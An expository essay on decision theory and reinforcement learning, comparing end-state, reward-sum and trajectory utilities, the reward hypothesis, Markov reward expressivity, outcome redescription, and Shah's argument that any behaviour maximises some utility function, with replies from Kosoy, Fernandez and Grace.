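A discounted sum of rewards adds up a number for each step, and may give later steps less weight:

u(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹·r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁).

Here r is the reward function, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 1, this is a plain sum.

An unrestricted trajectory utility may depend on anything that happened along the way:

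u(τ) = U(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ).

The theorem covers all three, because each is a function of the trajectory. An agent with an end-state utility satisfies the same four axioms as any other expected-utility maximiser. It is also indifferent between trajectories that end in the same state, so it does not care whether it gets LR for certain or an even chance of LR and RL.

On the line, every end-state utility is also a sum of rewards. If γ is 1 and the reward for each step is U(new position) − U(old position), the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to U(sₙ) − U(s₀). Since s₀ is the same for every walk, this total differs from U(sₙ) only by a constant. Every sum of rewards is also a trajectory utility, so each class contains the one before it.

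### Which walks can be uniquely best?

With two steps, an end-state utility can make LL or RR uniquely best, but not LR or RL, because those two end in the same place and so have the same utility. A trajectory utility can make any of the four uniquely best, for example by assigning utility 1 to LR and 0 to the rest.

A walk of n steps, each left or right, has 2ⁿ possible sequences but only n + 1 end positions. The number of sequences with k steps to the right is n!/(k!(n − k)!), which is 1 only when k is 0 or n. So an end-state utility can make only two sequences uniquely best, all left and all right, however long the walk is. With ten steps, 252 of the 1,024 sequences return to the start, and an agent with an end-state utility is indifferent between them.

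An agent with an end-state utility can still walk LR. If it likes position 0 best, LR and RL are tied as its best options, and it may choose LR for no particular reason. But if it would pay even a penny to walk LR instead of RL, its utility depends on more than its final position and how much money it has.

Sums of rewards fall in between. They can make any two-step sequence uniquely best. For example, a reward of 1 for stepping left from 0 and another 1 for stepping right from −1 gives LR a total of 2, and no other sequence gets more than 1. They can also make any of the eight three-step sequences uniquely best, but the first failures come at four steps. Suppose a postwoman has a letter for the house at −1 and another for the house at 1, and must be back at 0 after four steps. She can walk LRRL or RLLR. Let x be the total reward for going left and back, and y the total for going right and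 back. LRRL is worth x + y, while LRLR is worth 2x and RLRL is worth 2y. Since x + y cannot be greater than both 2x and 2y, LRRL can at best tie. The same goes for RLLR. Discounting doesn't help, because the values become x + γ²y, x + γ²x and y + γ²y, and the first still can't exceed both of the others.

If rewards depend only on her position and her step, she gets the same reward for her second visit to a house as for her first.

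| | End-state utility | Sum of rewards | Trajectory utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step walks that can be uniquely best | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Four-step walks that can be uniquely best | 2 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Numbers needed to specify u for ten steps | 11 | 38 | 1,024 |

The last row shows why people use the narrower classes anyway. A modeller who can describe an agent with 38 rewards has much less to work out than one who has to value 1,024 walks separately.

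### What it takes to get a sum of rewards

Sums of rewards are standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science where agents learn from numerical rewards. Researchers often assume what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives over time. The four axioms allow any utility function over trajectories, so the hypothesis needs further conditions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh identify three possible conditions, each stronger than the last.

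The weakest is memorylessness. Let F and G be two possible futures from some state s, which may be lotteries, and let τ be any trajectory that ends in s. Write τ·F for τ followed by F. Memorylessness requires that

τ·F ≽ τ·G if and only if F ≽ G.

In other words, the past never reverses a preference between futures. The postwoman violates this condition because she is back at 0 after either LR or RL, but would rather go right next after LR and left next after RL.

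One might expect memoryless preferences to give a sum of rewards, but they give something more general. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences satisfy the four axioms and memorylessness if and only if each transition t (a state, an action and the next state) has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)·u(τ).

The multiplier changes how much everything after t matters. Suppose a different postwoman gets 1 for every trip to the left house and 2 for every trip to the right house, including repeat visits. The right house has a dog, and after each visit there she cares only a tenth as much about the rest of her round. Then LRRL is worth 1 + 2 = 3, RLLR is worth 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1, RLRL is worth 2.2 and LRLR is worth 2. If going further out than either house is bad enough, LRRL is uniquely best, which no plain sum could achieve. Whatever she has done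 before, she prefers the right house to the left one as her next visit, so her preferences are memoryless.

To get a plain sum, we need the multiplier to be 1 everywhere. The condition for this is additivity. For any trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in s, any futures F and G from s, any other lotteries X and Y, and any probability p,

p(τ₁·F) + (1 − p)X ≽ p(τ₁·G) + (1 − p)Y

if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. The lotteries X and Y are there to measure the size of the preference for F over G. If getting F instead of G exactly makes up for getting X instead of Y after one past, it must do so after every past. Memorylessness fixes only the direction of the preference. The postwoman with the dog fails additivity, because the difference between the two houses is 1 after a trip to the left but 0.1 after a trip to the right.

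The strongest condition, path-obliviousness, lets us replace the whole route, including the starting state, as long as the probabilities of the final states stay the same. The utility of a trajectory is then φ(final state) − φ(first state) for some function φ. This is an end-state utility when the agent always starts in the same state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that freestyle swimming is path-oblivious and figure skating is not, because skating judges score the whole routine.

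Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach a closely related result for agents that may not observe the full state. Their outcomes are histories of observations and actions, and they interpret the hypothesis so that a policy is better if its lottery over histories is preferred at every length from some point on. They add one axiom to the usual four, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires the agent to prefer t·F to t·G by γ(t) times as much as it prefers F to G. Preferences between lotteries can express this without mentioning utilities. Writing γ for γ(t), which must lie between 0 and 1, the axiom is

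1/(1 + γ)·(t·F) + γ/(1 + γ)·G ∼ 1/(1 + γ)·(t·G) + γ/(1 + γ)·F.

Suppose γ is 1 and a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets a good holiday or a dull week. The agent has to spend a day travelling before one of the two, and the axiom requires it to be indifferent about which. The day of travel lowers utility by the same amount in either case, even if it delays something much better.

Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold if and only if u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h) for every history h. Setting γ(t) to 1 everywhere gives a plain sum, a constant below 1 gives the usual discounted sum, and a value of 0 means that nothing after t counts. They also show that their axiom is equivalent to two earlier ones under different conditions on γ(t): memorylessness if γ(t) may be greater than 1, and additivity if γ(t) must be exactly 1.

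These conditions identify agents whose preferences have a convenient structure. They are not requirements of consistency in the way that transitivity is usually thought to be. For example, it is coherent to want both letters delivered.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

A reward function is Markov if it depends only on the most recent state and action (and perhaps the next state). In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks such a function can express. Alice must write a reward function that will lead Bob, a learning agent, to do the task she has in mind. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward function works.

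One example is "always move the same direction" on a grid. Alice accepts four policies (always left, always right, always up and always down) and wants each to do better than any policy that mixes directions, but no Markov reward based on grid position achieves this. A smaller example has two states with the same two actions in each. Alice wants Bob to choose a different action in each state, so she accepts "action 1, then action 2" and "action 2, then action 1". If both are best, the two actions must be equally good in each state, so choosing the same action twice, which Alice wanted to rule out, is just as good.

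Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to temporal γ-indifference, since Alice's preference between the actions in one state depends on what Bob did in the other. A trajectory utility can express this preference. But Abel and colleagues give another example that even a trajectory utility can't express. Alice accepts only one policy, and it differs from one she rejects only in what Bob would have done in a state he never reaches. Both policies give the same lottery over trajectories, so any expected-utility maximiser in this model is indifferent between them.

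Such failures also occur when tasks are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of a range of small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of the settings, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the number was higher when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a given environment or establishes that there isn't one. Alice needs to know the environment, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward function working in both.

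*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows exactly when a Markov reward can express three kinds of task: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

Some of these tasks fail for a reason that more memory would not fix. Suppose a delivery firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average emissions to 1 unit or less. Route A earns 1 and emits 1, route B earns 3 and emits 2, and staying at home earns and emits nothing. The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But it prefers an even chance of B and staying at home to an even chance of A and staying at home, because the first gamble stays within the limit, emitting 1 on average, and earns 1.5 on average instead of 0.5. These preferences violate independence, so no trajectory utility represents them,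 however much history it takes into account. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that goals with such constraints do not always count as goals in their sense.

Attitudes to risk are less clear-cut. In another of their examples, chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it will choose the opposite of what chance gave it, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding the first payment to the state. Rewarding a total of 1 then reproduces the behaviour. But a penalty on variance is not an average over trajectories, so the agent's full ranking of lotteries can still violate independence.

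The four original axioms rule out other goals too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. The writer who has no view on how one more novel weighs against doing a job slightly better has no reward function, even if her preferences are memoryless.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends the theory to agents that violate continuity. Each event has a list of rewards instead of a single one, and the agent compares the totals in order of priority, so later entries matter only when the earlier ones tie. In the simplest case, one outcome is so bad that a lottery with any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe lottery. The agent then keeps track of two quantities, the probability of staying safe and the expected sum of ordinary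 rewards. It takes the safer option even if that means giving up a high reward, and compares ordinary rewards only when the options are equally safe.

The same mathematics works, with matrices in place of the multipliers. It is less clear that anyone should have such preferences. Real options are hardly ever exactly equally safe, so the agent would almost always choose on safety alone, and it would not cross the street to pick up the $10 bill.

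### Writing history into the state

The line-walk results depended on describing the state as a position. If the state also includes which letters the first postwoman has delivered, an end-state utility of 1 for "at 0 with both letters delivered" and 0 for everything else represents her preference exactly. With two steps, the state only needs to include the direction of the first one. LR then ends at "0, having first gone left" and RL at "0, having first gone right", so an end-state utility can make either uniquely best.

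We can do the same for the man who promised to collect his sister from the station by adding to the state a bit that is 0 at noon and becomes 1 if he breaks his promise. If a neighbour drives her home while he stays in, the evening ends with the bit at 1, and an end-state utility can rank that evening below one on which he went to collect her.

If the state records the entire history, every trajectory ends in its own state and the three classes coincide. Any trajectory utility u can then be written as a sum of rewards, because if the reward for a transition t after history h is u(h·t) − u(h), the intermediate terms cancel. Bowling and colleagues observe that this makes the reward hypothesis trivially true for anyone who satisfies the four axioms. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same cancellation to split a whole sequence's reward into per-step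 terms when each state stores the history up to that step. So whether an agent "cares only about the end state" depends partly on how the modeller describes states.

The number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, and a walk of 30 steps already has more than a billion. Because of this growth, Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn rewards based on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues add that a limited agent or a limited observer may be unable to compute such rewards.

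In practice, people record only the part of the history that affects the reward. A reward machine, for instance, is a small automaton that runs alongside the environment and changes state when certain events occur. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) explains that the reward is then Markov in the combined state of the environment and the machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives a mining example where the reward is 1 if the agent has previously collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. Standard learning algorithms work on the combined state but can fail if given only the environment's state.

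A machine with finitely many states cannot count without limit. It could check that a worker who loaded up to ten crates also unloaded them all, but not if the number of crates had no upper limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) avoids this problem by using a specification language that has its own memory. Another approach is to add a running total to the state. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that does this for goals such as keeping a total within a certain range.

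Another problem is that the world may contain no record of what happened. The letters are an easy case because undelivered letters are still in the postwoman's bag, and a good description of the world at that moment would mention them anyway. But the broken promise may leave no trace. By seven the sister is at home, she may believe that the trains were early, and the man himself may forget. What happens afterwards may not depend at all on what he did at half past five, yet he may still think the evening went worse because of it.

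Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by arguing that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. The promise example suggests that this doesn't follow, because a state can contain enough information to predict what will happen without containing enough to judge how things went.

The promise bit therefore changes the meaning of "end-state utility". A world-state was supposed to be a snapshot of the world at one time, and a snapshot taken at seven need not include the bit. We could base the man's utility on a physical record instead, such as his diary, but then he could raise his utility by tearing out a page. He cannot change the bit that way, because it represents a fact about the past.

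Finally, a larger state doesn't repair preferences that violate the four axioms. The delivery firm still violates independence when each state lists every journey its vans have made.

### Preferring A to B and still moving from A to B

Much of the confusion about states and trajectories comes from diagrams in which an arrow between two states shows which one the agent prefers. nostalgebraist's *A confusion about preference orderings* discusses these diagrams. Suppose an agent is in state A. It likes C best, then A, then B. It can't go directly from A to C, but it can go from A to B and from B to C. If it moves only to states it likes better, it will stay at A. But an agent that can plan two steps ahead will move to B, although it prefers A to B, because B leads to C.

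Suppose each day in A is worth 1, each day in B is worth 0 and each day in C is worth 2. Over ten days, staying in A gives 10, while one day in B and nine in C give 18. With only one day left, the agent should stay in A. If the days go on forever with a discount factor of γ, moving is better whenever γ is greater than 1/2. The agent ranks the states the same way in every case, and only the time left or the discount factor changes.

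An arrow from B to A could therefore mean either that the agent would pick A over B if this were its only choice and nothing happened afterwards, or that the agent will in fact move from B to A and not the other way. The second meaning depends on which moves are possible. If somebody thought of a scheme with several steps, we would have to conclude that they had suddenly begun to prefer each stage to the one before. The post favours the first meaning because it keeps what an agent wants separate from what it can reach. Reinforcement learning already separates these, using reward for how good a state is in itself and value for how good it is to be there, given what the agent can do next.

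The same ambiguity affects attempts to learn people's goals from their choices. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person comparing two short clips of a robot that is meant to reach some treasure. In the first clip the robot takes one step to the left edge of a grid, and in the second it takes two steps. Each step has a reward of −1, so the first clip has the higher total reward. But the person will prefer the second if she thinks the left edge is a dead end, and the first if she thinks the robot will reappear on the right. A chess player may likewise prefer a sequence in which she captures the queen because she expects it to help her win, which is all she wants. The paper models such choices by adding the person's estimate of future reward to the rewards in the clip. Under the paper's axioms, this recovers the right reward function even if her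 estimate is based on false beliefs.

The planner's behaviour no longer looks odd if we rank courses of events instead of states, since it prefers "a day in B and then C" to "A throughout". nostalgebraist allows for this by adding states such as "in A after following a certain route", which again writes history into the state. Several commenters on the post went further, arguing that decision theory had always been about whole histories of the world.

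nostalgebraist replied that this would leave the theory with very little content. Nobody ever chooses between two complete descriptions of the rest of their life. If the histories are just labels, an agent could have wildly different preferences from one moment to the next without breaking any rule, and what remains is "only a bit of dull, trivial, and unmotivated mathematics".

One commenter answered that modellers group together the histories between which an agent is indifferent. For example, a man likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap every Saturday and Monday. His preferences concern only shirts, days and money, so we don't need to describe the rest of the universe. They are consistent, even though he keeps paying to return to a shirt he had before. The commenter thought that people's past trades usually don't affect which outcomes they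 prefer, and that this is enough structure for a theory with some content.

That assumption is close to memorylessness. It is a claim about what people care about, and for shirts it is very plausible. nostalgebraist makes a similar assumption. He would compare two possible lives by combining his preferences about the individual events in them. If he combined them by adding, he would need either additive preferences or a list of events that already includes the relevant history. The man with the sister could add up the events of his evening, but only if "stayed in and read" counted as a different event when he had promised at noon to go to the station.

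## If any behaviour maximises some utility function, what does the model claim?

A trajectory includes the agent's own actions, and the axioms place no limit on how an agent may value them. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah concludes that every policy, however pointless, maximises some utility function. He notes that others had constructed such utility functions before him. The construction is a short mathematical version of nostalgebraist's complaint about ranking whole histories.

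### Shah's construction

Let h be a history, meaning everything that has happened up to some moment. Suppose we know an agent's whole policy, and so know which action it would take after every possible h. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns 1 at every step, because it always follows its policy. Any other action would earn 0 for that step. Over a fixed number of steps, no other behaviour can earn a higher total, whatever the policy is and however the environment responds.

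A robot that only twitches has a policy of twitching after every history, so U gives 1 for a twitch and 0 for anything else. Over three seconds the robot scores 3, the maximum, which makes it an expected-utility maximiser.

The number of steps has to be fixed for this to work. Suppose the robot's battery lasts three seconds, and one second at a charger would add ten more. If we stop counting when the battery dies, twitching throughout still earns 3. But recharging first would earn 0 for that second and then 1 for each of the next twelve. The robot never recharges, so it no longer maximises the total. We can fix this by scoring the whole trajectory at once:

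u(τ) = 1 if every action in τ is the one that the policy takes, and 0 otherwise.

The robot's policy now has an expected utility of 1. Any policy that might ever act differently has an expected utility below 1, even if it leads to a million more twitches.

The two utility functions describe very different robots. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would keep its battery charged. Shah's robot twitches until it stops. If it breaks down, we can write a utility function that assigns 1 to breaking down at exactly that moment.

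The construction proves that every deterministic policy is optimal for some utility function over trajectories. A randomised policy's expected utility is an average over the deterministic policies it mixes, so it can never beat all of them. If every trajectory has the same utility, it ties for best, but so does every other policy.

This doesn't prove that the robot contains anything like U, or that it has preferences at all. It doesn't help us predict the robot either, because we have to know its policy before we can write down U. It also leaves most of the robot's supposed ranking undetermined. With two possible actions per second, there are eight three-second trajectories and 28 pairs of them. By watching the robot twitch three times, we learn at most how one trajectory compares with the other seven, which leaves 21 pairs unknown. We couldn't observe cyclic preferences, because the same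 trajectory wins every comparison we can observe.

Shah gives two more examples: an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and one whose action for each history was generated at random. Neither is trying to achieve anything in the ordinary sense. So we can't conclude that an agent has goals just because its behaviour maximises some utility function. This matters for arguments about AI that assume an intelligent system must maximise expected utility.

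The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepted this in a review of the post, but she thought Shah had argued against the wrong claim. Shah was responding to writings by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Kosoy read Yudkowsky as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected-utility maximiser, so expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. The twitching robot is not a counterexample to that claim. But Kosoy agreed that the claim is vacuous without further constraints. She concluded that von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions are not good enough for studying goals, and that researchers should look for better ones.

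### Adding the content back

Most of the axioms are about probabilities, which a robot in a predictable world never has to deal with. So one way to give the model content is to observe choices between lotteries whose probabilities are known. Suppose a woman prefers a week's holiday for certain to a 0.8 chance of a fortnight. She also prefers a 0.2 chance of a fortnight to a 0.25 chance of a week. She gets nothing if she loses. Let the utility of a fortnight be 1 and the utility of nothing be 0. Her first preference then requires the utility of a week to be more than 0.8. Her second requires 0.2 to be more than 0.25 times that utility, so the utility of a week must be less than 0.8. No utility function over these three prizes fits both choices.

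She violates the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* explains that this axiom forces preferences to be linear in probabilities, so moving a tenth of the probability from "nothing" to "a fortnight" has to be worth the same whatever the odds were before.

But she might reply that getting nothing feels worse when she could have had a week for certain. Then "nothing" in the first choice is a different outcome from "nothing" in the second, and a utility function can fit her choices after all. If outcomes are complete trajectories, they always include what the agent turned down, so no two real choices offer the same prizes. Observing choices between lotteries therefore helps only if the modeller treats some outcomes as the same across choices.

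It can also help to know what the agent would do if different actions led to the same results. Knowing what it would do after other histories doesn't help, because Shah's construction already covers the whole policy. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing the left of two levers. It might want food, or it might just like pressing the left lever. If we swap the wiring and the rat learns to press the right lever, a utility function that depends only on food still fits, but one that depends only on which lever is pressed does not. The twitching robot would twitch however we wired the room. Still, a utility function that rewards "left before the swap, right afterwards" also fits the rat, so the experimenter has to rule out functions like that.

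The most direct way to make the model claim something is to restrict what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are combinations of a city and a bank balance, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has made a mistake, because she is back where she started with less money. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines the airline boasting that it has money-pumped her. But she may have wanted to see Paris and come home, and outcomes defined this way leave out the trip.

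The restriction therefore gives the theory content, but it also rules out some sensible goals. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, gives the example of someone who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years. Like the brother's broken promise, her success may leave no reliable record in any one world-state.

Even if outcomes are restricted to world-states, any behaviour can maximise expected utility if the agent is indifferent between all world-states or has strange enough beliefs. A thirsty man who walks away from a well maximises expected utility if he is sure the water is poisoned. The axioms don't rule out either case, so the modeller also has to make the sensible assumptions that the agent is not indifferent to nearly everything and that its beliefs are reasonable.

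A compromise is to keep trajectories as the outcomes but group those that differ only in ways nobody is likely to care about. Two random patterns of twitching would then count as one outcome, so no utility function could favour the one the robot happened to produce.

### Preferring simple utility functions

Another approach is to allow every utility function but take only the simple ones seriously. Shah's function for an arbitrary policy is essentially a table with an entry for every history, whereas "win the game" is a short description that accounts for many chess moves. Shah expects that an agent which explicitly represents and maximises a utility function would usually behave as if it had goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple to be written down.

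Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, turns this into a definition by calling a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected-utility maximiser. He means "best" in two senses, one of which is taking the least time and effort. We could predict a chess program's moves by working through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what we would do in its position if we wanted to win.

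The other is about the length of the program needed to predict the robot. A program that predicts the twitching robot could just print "twitch" over and over. It could instead model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the movement that scores highest on a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the robot actually causes. The second program is much longer and predicts nothing more. Fernandez compares the utility function to the theory that "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it", which fits any event once it has happened.

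On this definition, "the agent maximises expected utility" is a claim that could be false. A utility function fits the robot perfectly, but the robot is not goal-directed. A chess program is goal-directed even though it sometimes makes bad moves. However, whether a system counts as goal-directed may depend on who is predicting its behaviour. Shah replied that for many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal. The length of the program depends on the programming language rather than the observer, but Fernandez points out that switching languages changes the length by at most a constant.

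Another commenter raised a practical problem. To find out whether the utility model predicts a system best, we may have to work out what the system does and compare that with what various maximisers would do. By then we already know what the system does, so we learn nothing new from the model. This is less of a problem when we can test the model on some of the system's behaviour and use it to predict the rest.

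### Machina's mother and Broome's mountaineer

Philosophers were discussing a version of this problem long before Shah. It came up in connection with examples like Machina's mother, who would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it to either child outright. Write A for "Abbie gets the treat" and B for "Ben gets the treat", and suppose the mother is indifferent between them. By independence, mixing each of them half and half with B should leave her indifferent:

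½A + ½B ∼ ½B + ½B = B.

So the coin toss should be exactly as good as giving the treat to Ben. But she strictly prefers the toss.

As before, the conflict disappears if each outcome also includes whether the child won the treat in a fair toss or was simply given it. This seems to be the right description, because she cares about fairness. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) treats redescription as a general strategy for defending the axioms against counterexamples, some of which deserve attention because the preferences in them seem reasonable.

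The new description creates a problem because the theorem requires the mother to rank every lottery over the four new outcomes, including some that could not exist. For example, she has to rank an even chance of "Abbie is handed the treat without a toss" and "Ben is handed the treat without a toss". She also has to rank "Abbie wins a fair toss" with probability 1, although nobody is certain to win a fair toss.

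John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) has an example where the same strategy removes a cycle. Buchak describes it as follows. Maurice prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because Rome bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. This looks like a violation of transitivity. But suppose that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Then he can have the ranking

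home (instead of Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (instead of mountaineering),

which is perfectly transitive. It implies that he prefers the first way of staying at home to the last, but he could never face a choice between those two. Broome calls such preferences "non-practical".

But this works for everyone. If we always include the rejected alternative in the outcome, three options become six outcomes, and each appears in only one of the three pairwise choices, so no set of choices can form a cycle. The theorist can fill in the non-practical preferences however she likes, so transitivity no longer rules anything out. Buchak points out that it also becomes hard to learn anything about Maurice, because different ways of filling in those preferences give him different beliefs and desires.

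Broome's solution is to allow only some redescriptions. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, there is what he calls a rational requirement of indifference between them. It is reasonable for the mother to care whether a child won the treat fairly, so her redescription is allowed. Maurice's is allowed if it is reasonable to care about cowardice. But suppose someone's choices among apples, bananas and cherries form a cycle, and he defends them by saying that a cherry is a different thing when the alternative was an apple. Unless he can give a reason why the alternative matters, he has to be indifferent between the two cherries, and his preferences are cyclic after all.

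### Can someone who takes preferences as given use Broome's answer?

Many decision theorists follow David Hume in thinking that reason does not tell us what to want. Hadrien Mamou discusses Broome's use of the problem against a moderate version of this view, on which rational preferences must obey axioms such as transitivity but face no further constraints. If Broome is right, transitivity does not constrain preferences unless a further constraint is added. But the constraint he proposes requires people to be indifferent between certain things, whatever they actually prefer, and a Humean rejects requirements of that kind.

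So a Humean can't simply adopt Broome's rule. Two alternatives depend on the agent's own attitudes instead of on what it is reasonable to care about. James Dreier would count two outcomes as different if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Philip Pettit would count them as different if they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Johanna Thoma notes in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory* that Pettit does not define wanting a property in terms of preferences between outcomes, which keeps his rule from being circular.

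Dreier's rule works if we can find out about Maurice's non-practical preferences, such as by asking him. If he says that he doesn't care what he turned down, we can't use what he turned down to remove the cycle. But if we have only his choices, the rule doesn't help, because no choice could reveal such a preference. The theorist would have to invent it, and could invent one for the man with the fruit too. Pettit's rule has the same limitation, since we need to know that Maurice dislikes being a coward and that the man with the fruit doesn't care about anything comparable.

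I think Humeans can therefore answer the charge of emptiness, but only if the preferences they take as given include more than choices. An economist who works with choices alone can still give the theory content by deciding that the outcomes are amounts of money or baskets of goods, but part of that content is then the economist's assumption that nothing else matters to the agent.

### The as-if and mentalist readings

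How serious this is depends on what a utility function is supposed to be. On the as-if reading, it is only a convenient summary of preferences. Thoma attributes this view to Savage, and Dreier has defended it in philosophy. On the mentalist reading, utility measures something in the agent's mind. Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) sets out the main alternative to Savage's theory, spoke of "desirabilities" and took them to be degrees of desire.

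The advice to maximise expected utility means different things on the two readings. If Jeffrey is right, someone may prefer A to C twice as strongly as she prefers B to C, believe A is likely enough to be worth pursuing, and still not pursue it, in which case she fails to maximise her expected utility. On the as-if reading she can't fail in this way, because if her preferences satisfy the axioms she already maximises the expectation of some utility function, and if they don't she has no utility function to maximise. A defender of this reading therefore has to take the advice to mean that her preferences should satisfy the axioms.

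This makes the as-if reading the more vulnerable one. If a utility function merely summarises behaviour, Shah's function for the twitching robot is as good as any other, though less convenient. To claim more, the theorist has to assume that something stays the same between choices. Suppose a man chooses tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday. If he strictly prefers what he chooses, no single utility function over tea and coffee fits both days, but one can if it treats tea on Monday and tea on Tuesday as different outcomes.

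In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed that a single utility function can account for a finite set of choices exactly when the choices meet a certain consistency condition. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) contrasts this result, which assumes that preferences stay constant, with the approach of Murray Rothbard, who objected to that assumption. The paper labels each choice with the time at which it happened, and accepts that no utility function can then be recovered, only a ranking at each moment. I think this is the honest position for anyone who rejects constancy, because a theorist can't treat every choice as unique and also claim to have discovered what a person wants.

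As-if theorists have a defence, because finding a single utility function that fits hundreds of choices between a few goods is a real discovery about those choices, whether or not the function corresponds to anything in the person's head. Thoma reports David Velleman's view that being an expected-utility maximiser makes people more intelligible to themselves and others, which gives them a reason to be one.

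On the mentalist reading, the theory can be false of an agent even when some utility function fits its behaviour. The twitching robot maximises its expected utility only if it has desires and its twitching serves them, and presumably it has none. The mentalist's difficulty is finding out what an agent's desires are. A representation theorem shows that we *can* describe someone as maximising a certain utility function, but other descriptions may fit her preferences equally well. Buchak cites Lyle Zynda's example of an agent who has the same preferences as an expected-utility maximiser, although his degrees of belief are not probabilities and he does not maximise expected utility relative to them.

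Inferring what an agent wants is even harder if the agent can make mistakes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that we can't learn both how rational an agent is and what it prefers just by observing it, unless we make normative assumptions. For example, an agent that perfectly maximises u behaves exactly like one that wants −u to be as high as possible but always picks the option that makes it lowest. The robot could even be an agent that wants to keep still and always fails.

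In practice, we don't take these possibilities seriously, because we assume that people are roughly rational. Buchak suggests making this assumption explicit. Suppose a man usually takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50%, but once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain. We could make his choice coherent by inventing a special outcome for that day, but if we never allow for mistakes, we can make sense of any behaviour while explaining very little. It is more natural to find the coherent set of preferences closest to his actual ones, treat those as showing what he wants, and conclude that he slipped up on this occasion.

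The mentalist also has to explain why people should maximise the *average* of their utilities. Thoma describes Richard Pettigrew's argument that if utility includes everything someone cares about, she should go by her best estimate of how much utility each act will bring. The best estimate is a probability-weighted average, because for any estimate that weights the possibilities in another way, some probability-weighted average is closer to the truth however things turn out.

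### Grace's argument that coherence exerts a force

Grace's response to Shah depends on a mentalist reading of preferences. She accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but thinks this shows much less than people assume. She argues that coherence arguments matter even if they only make some behaviour less likely, and that an agent's coherence depends on what it actually prefers and believes as well as on what it does.

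She imagines a creature called Alex, which twitches on the ground. An observer can describe Alex as wanting exactly those twitches. But suppose Alex really has several conflicting urges, notices the conflict and can change. Then it has a reason to change, and its behaviour will change too. The observer's utility function would not have predicted this.

Another of her examples is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for evenings alone. The program may have wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it only wants its user to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards.

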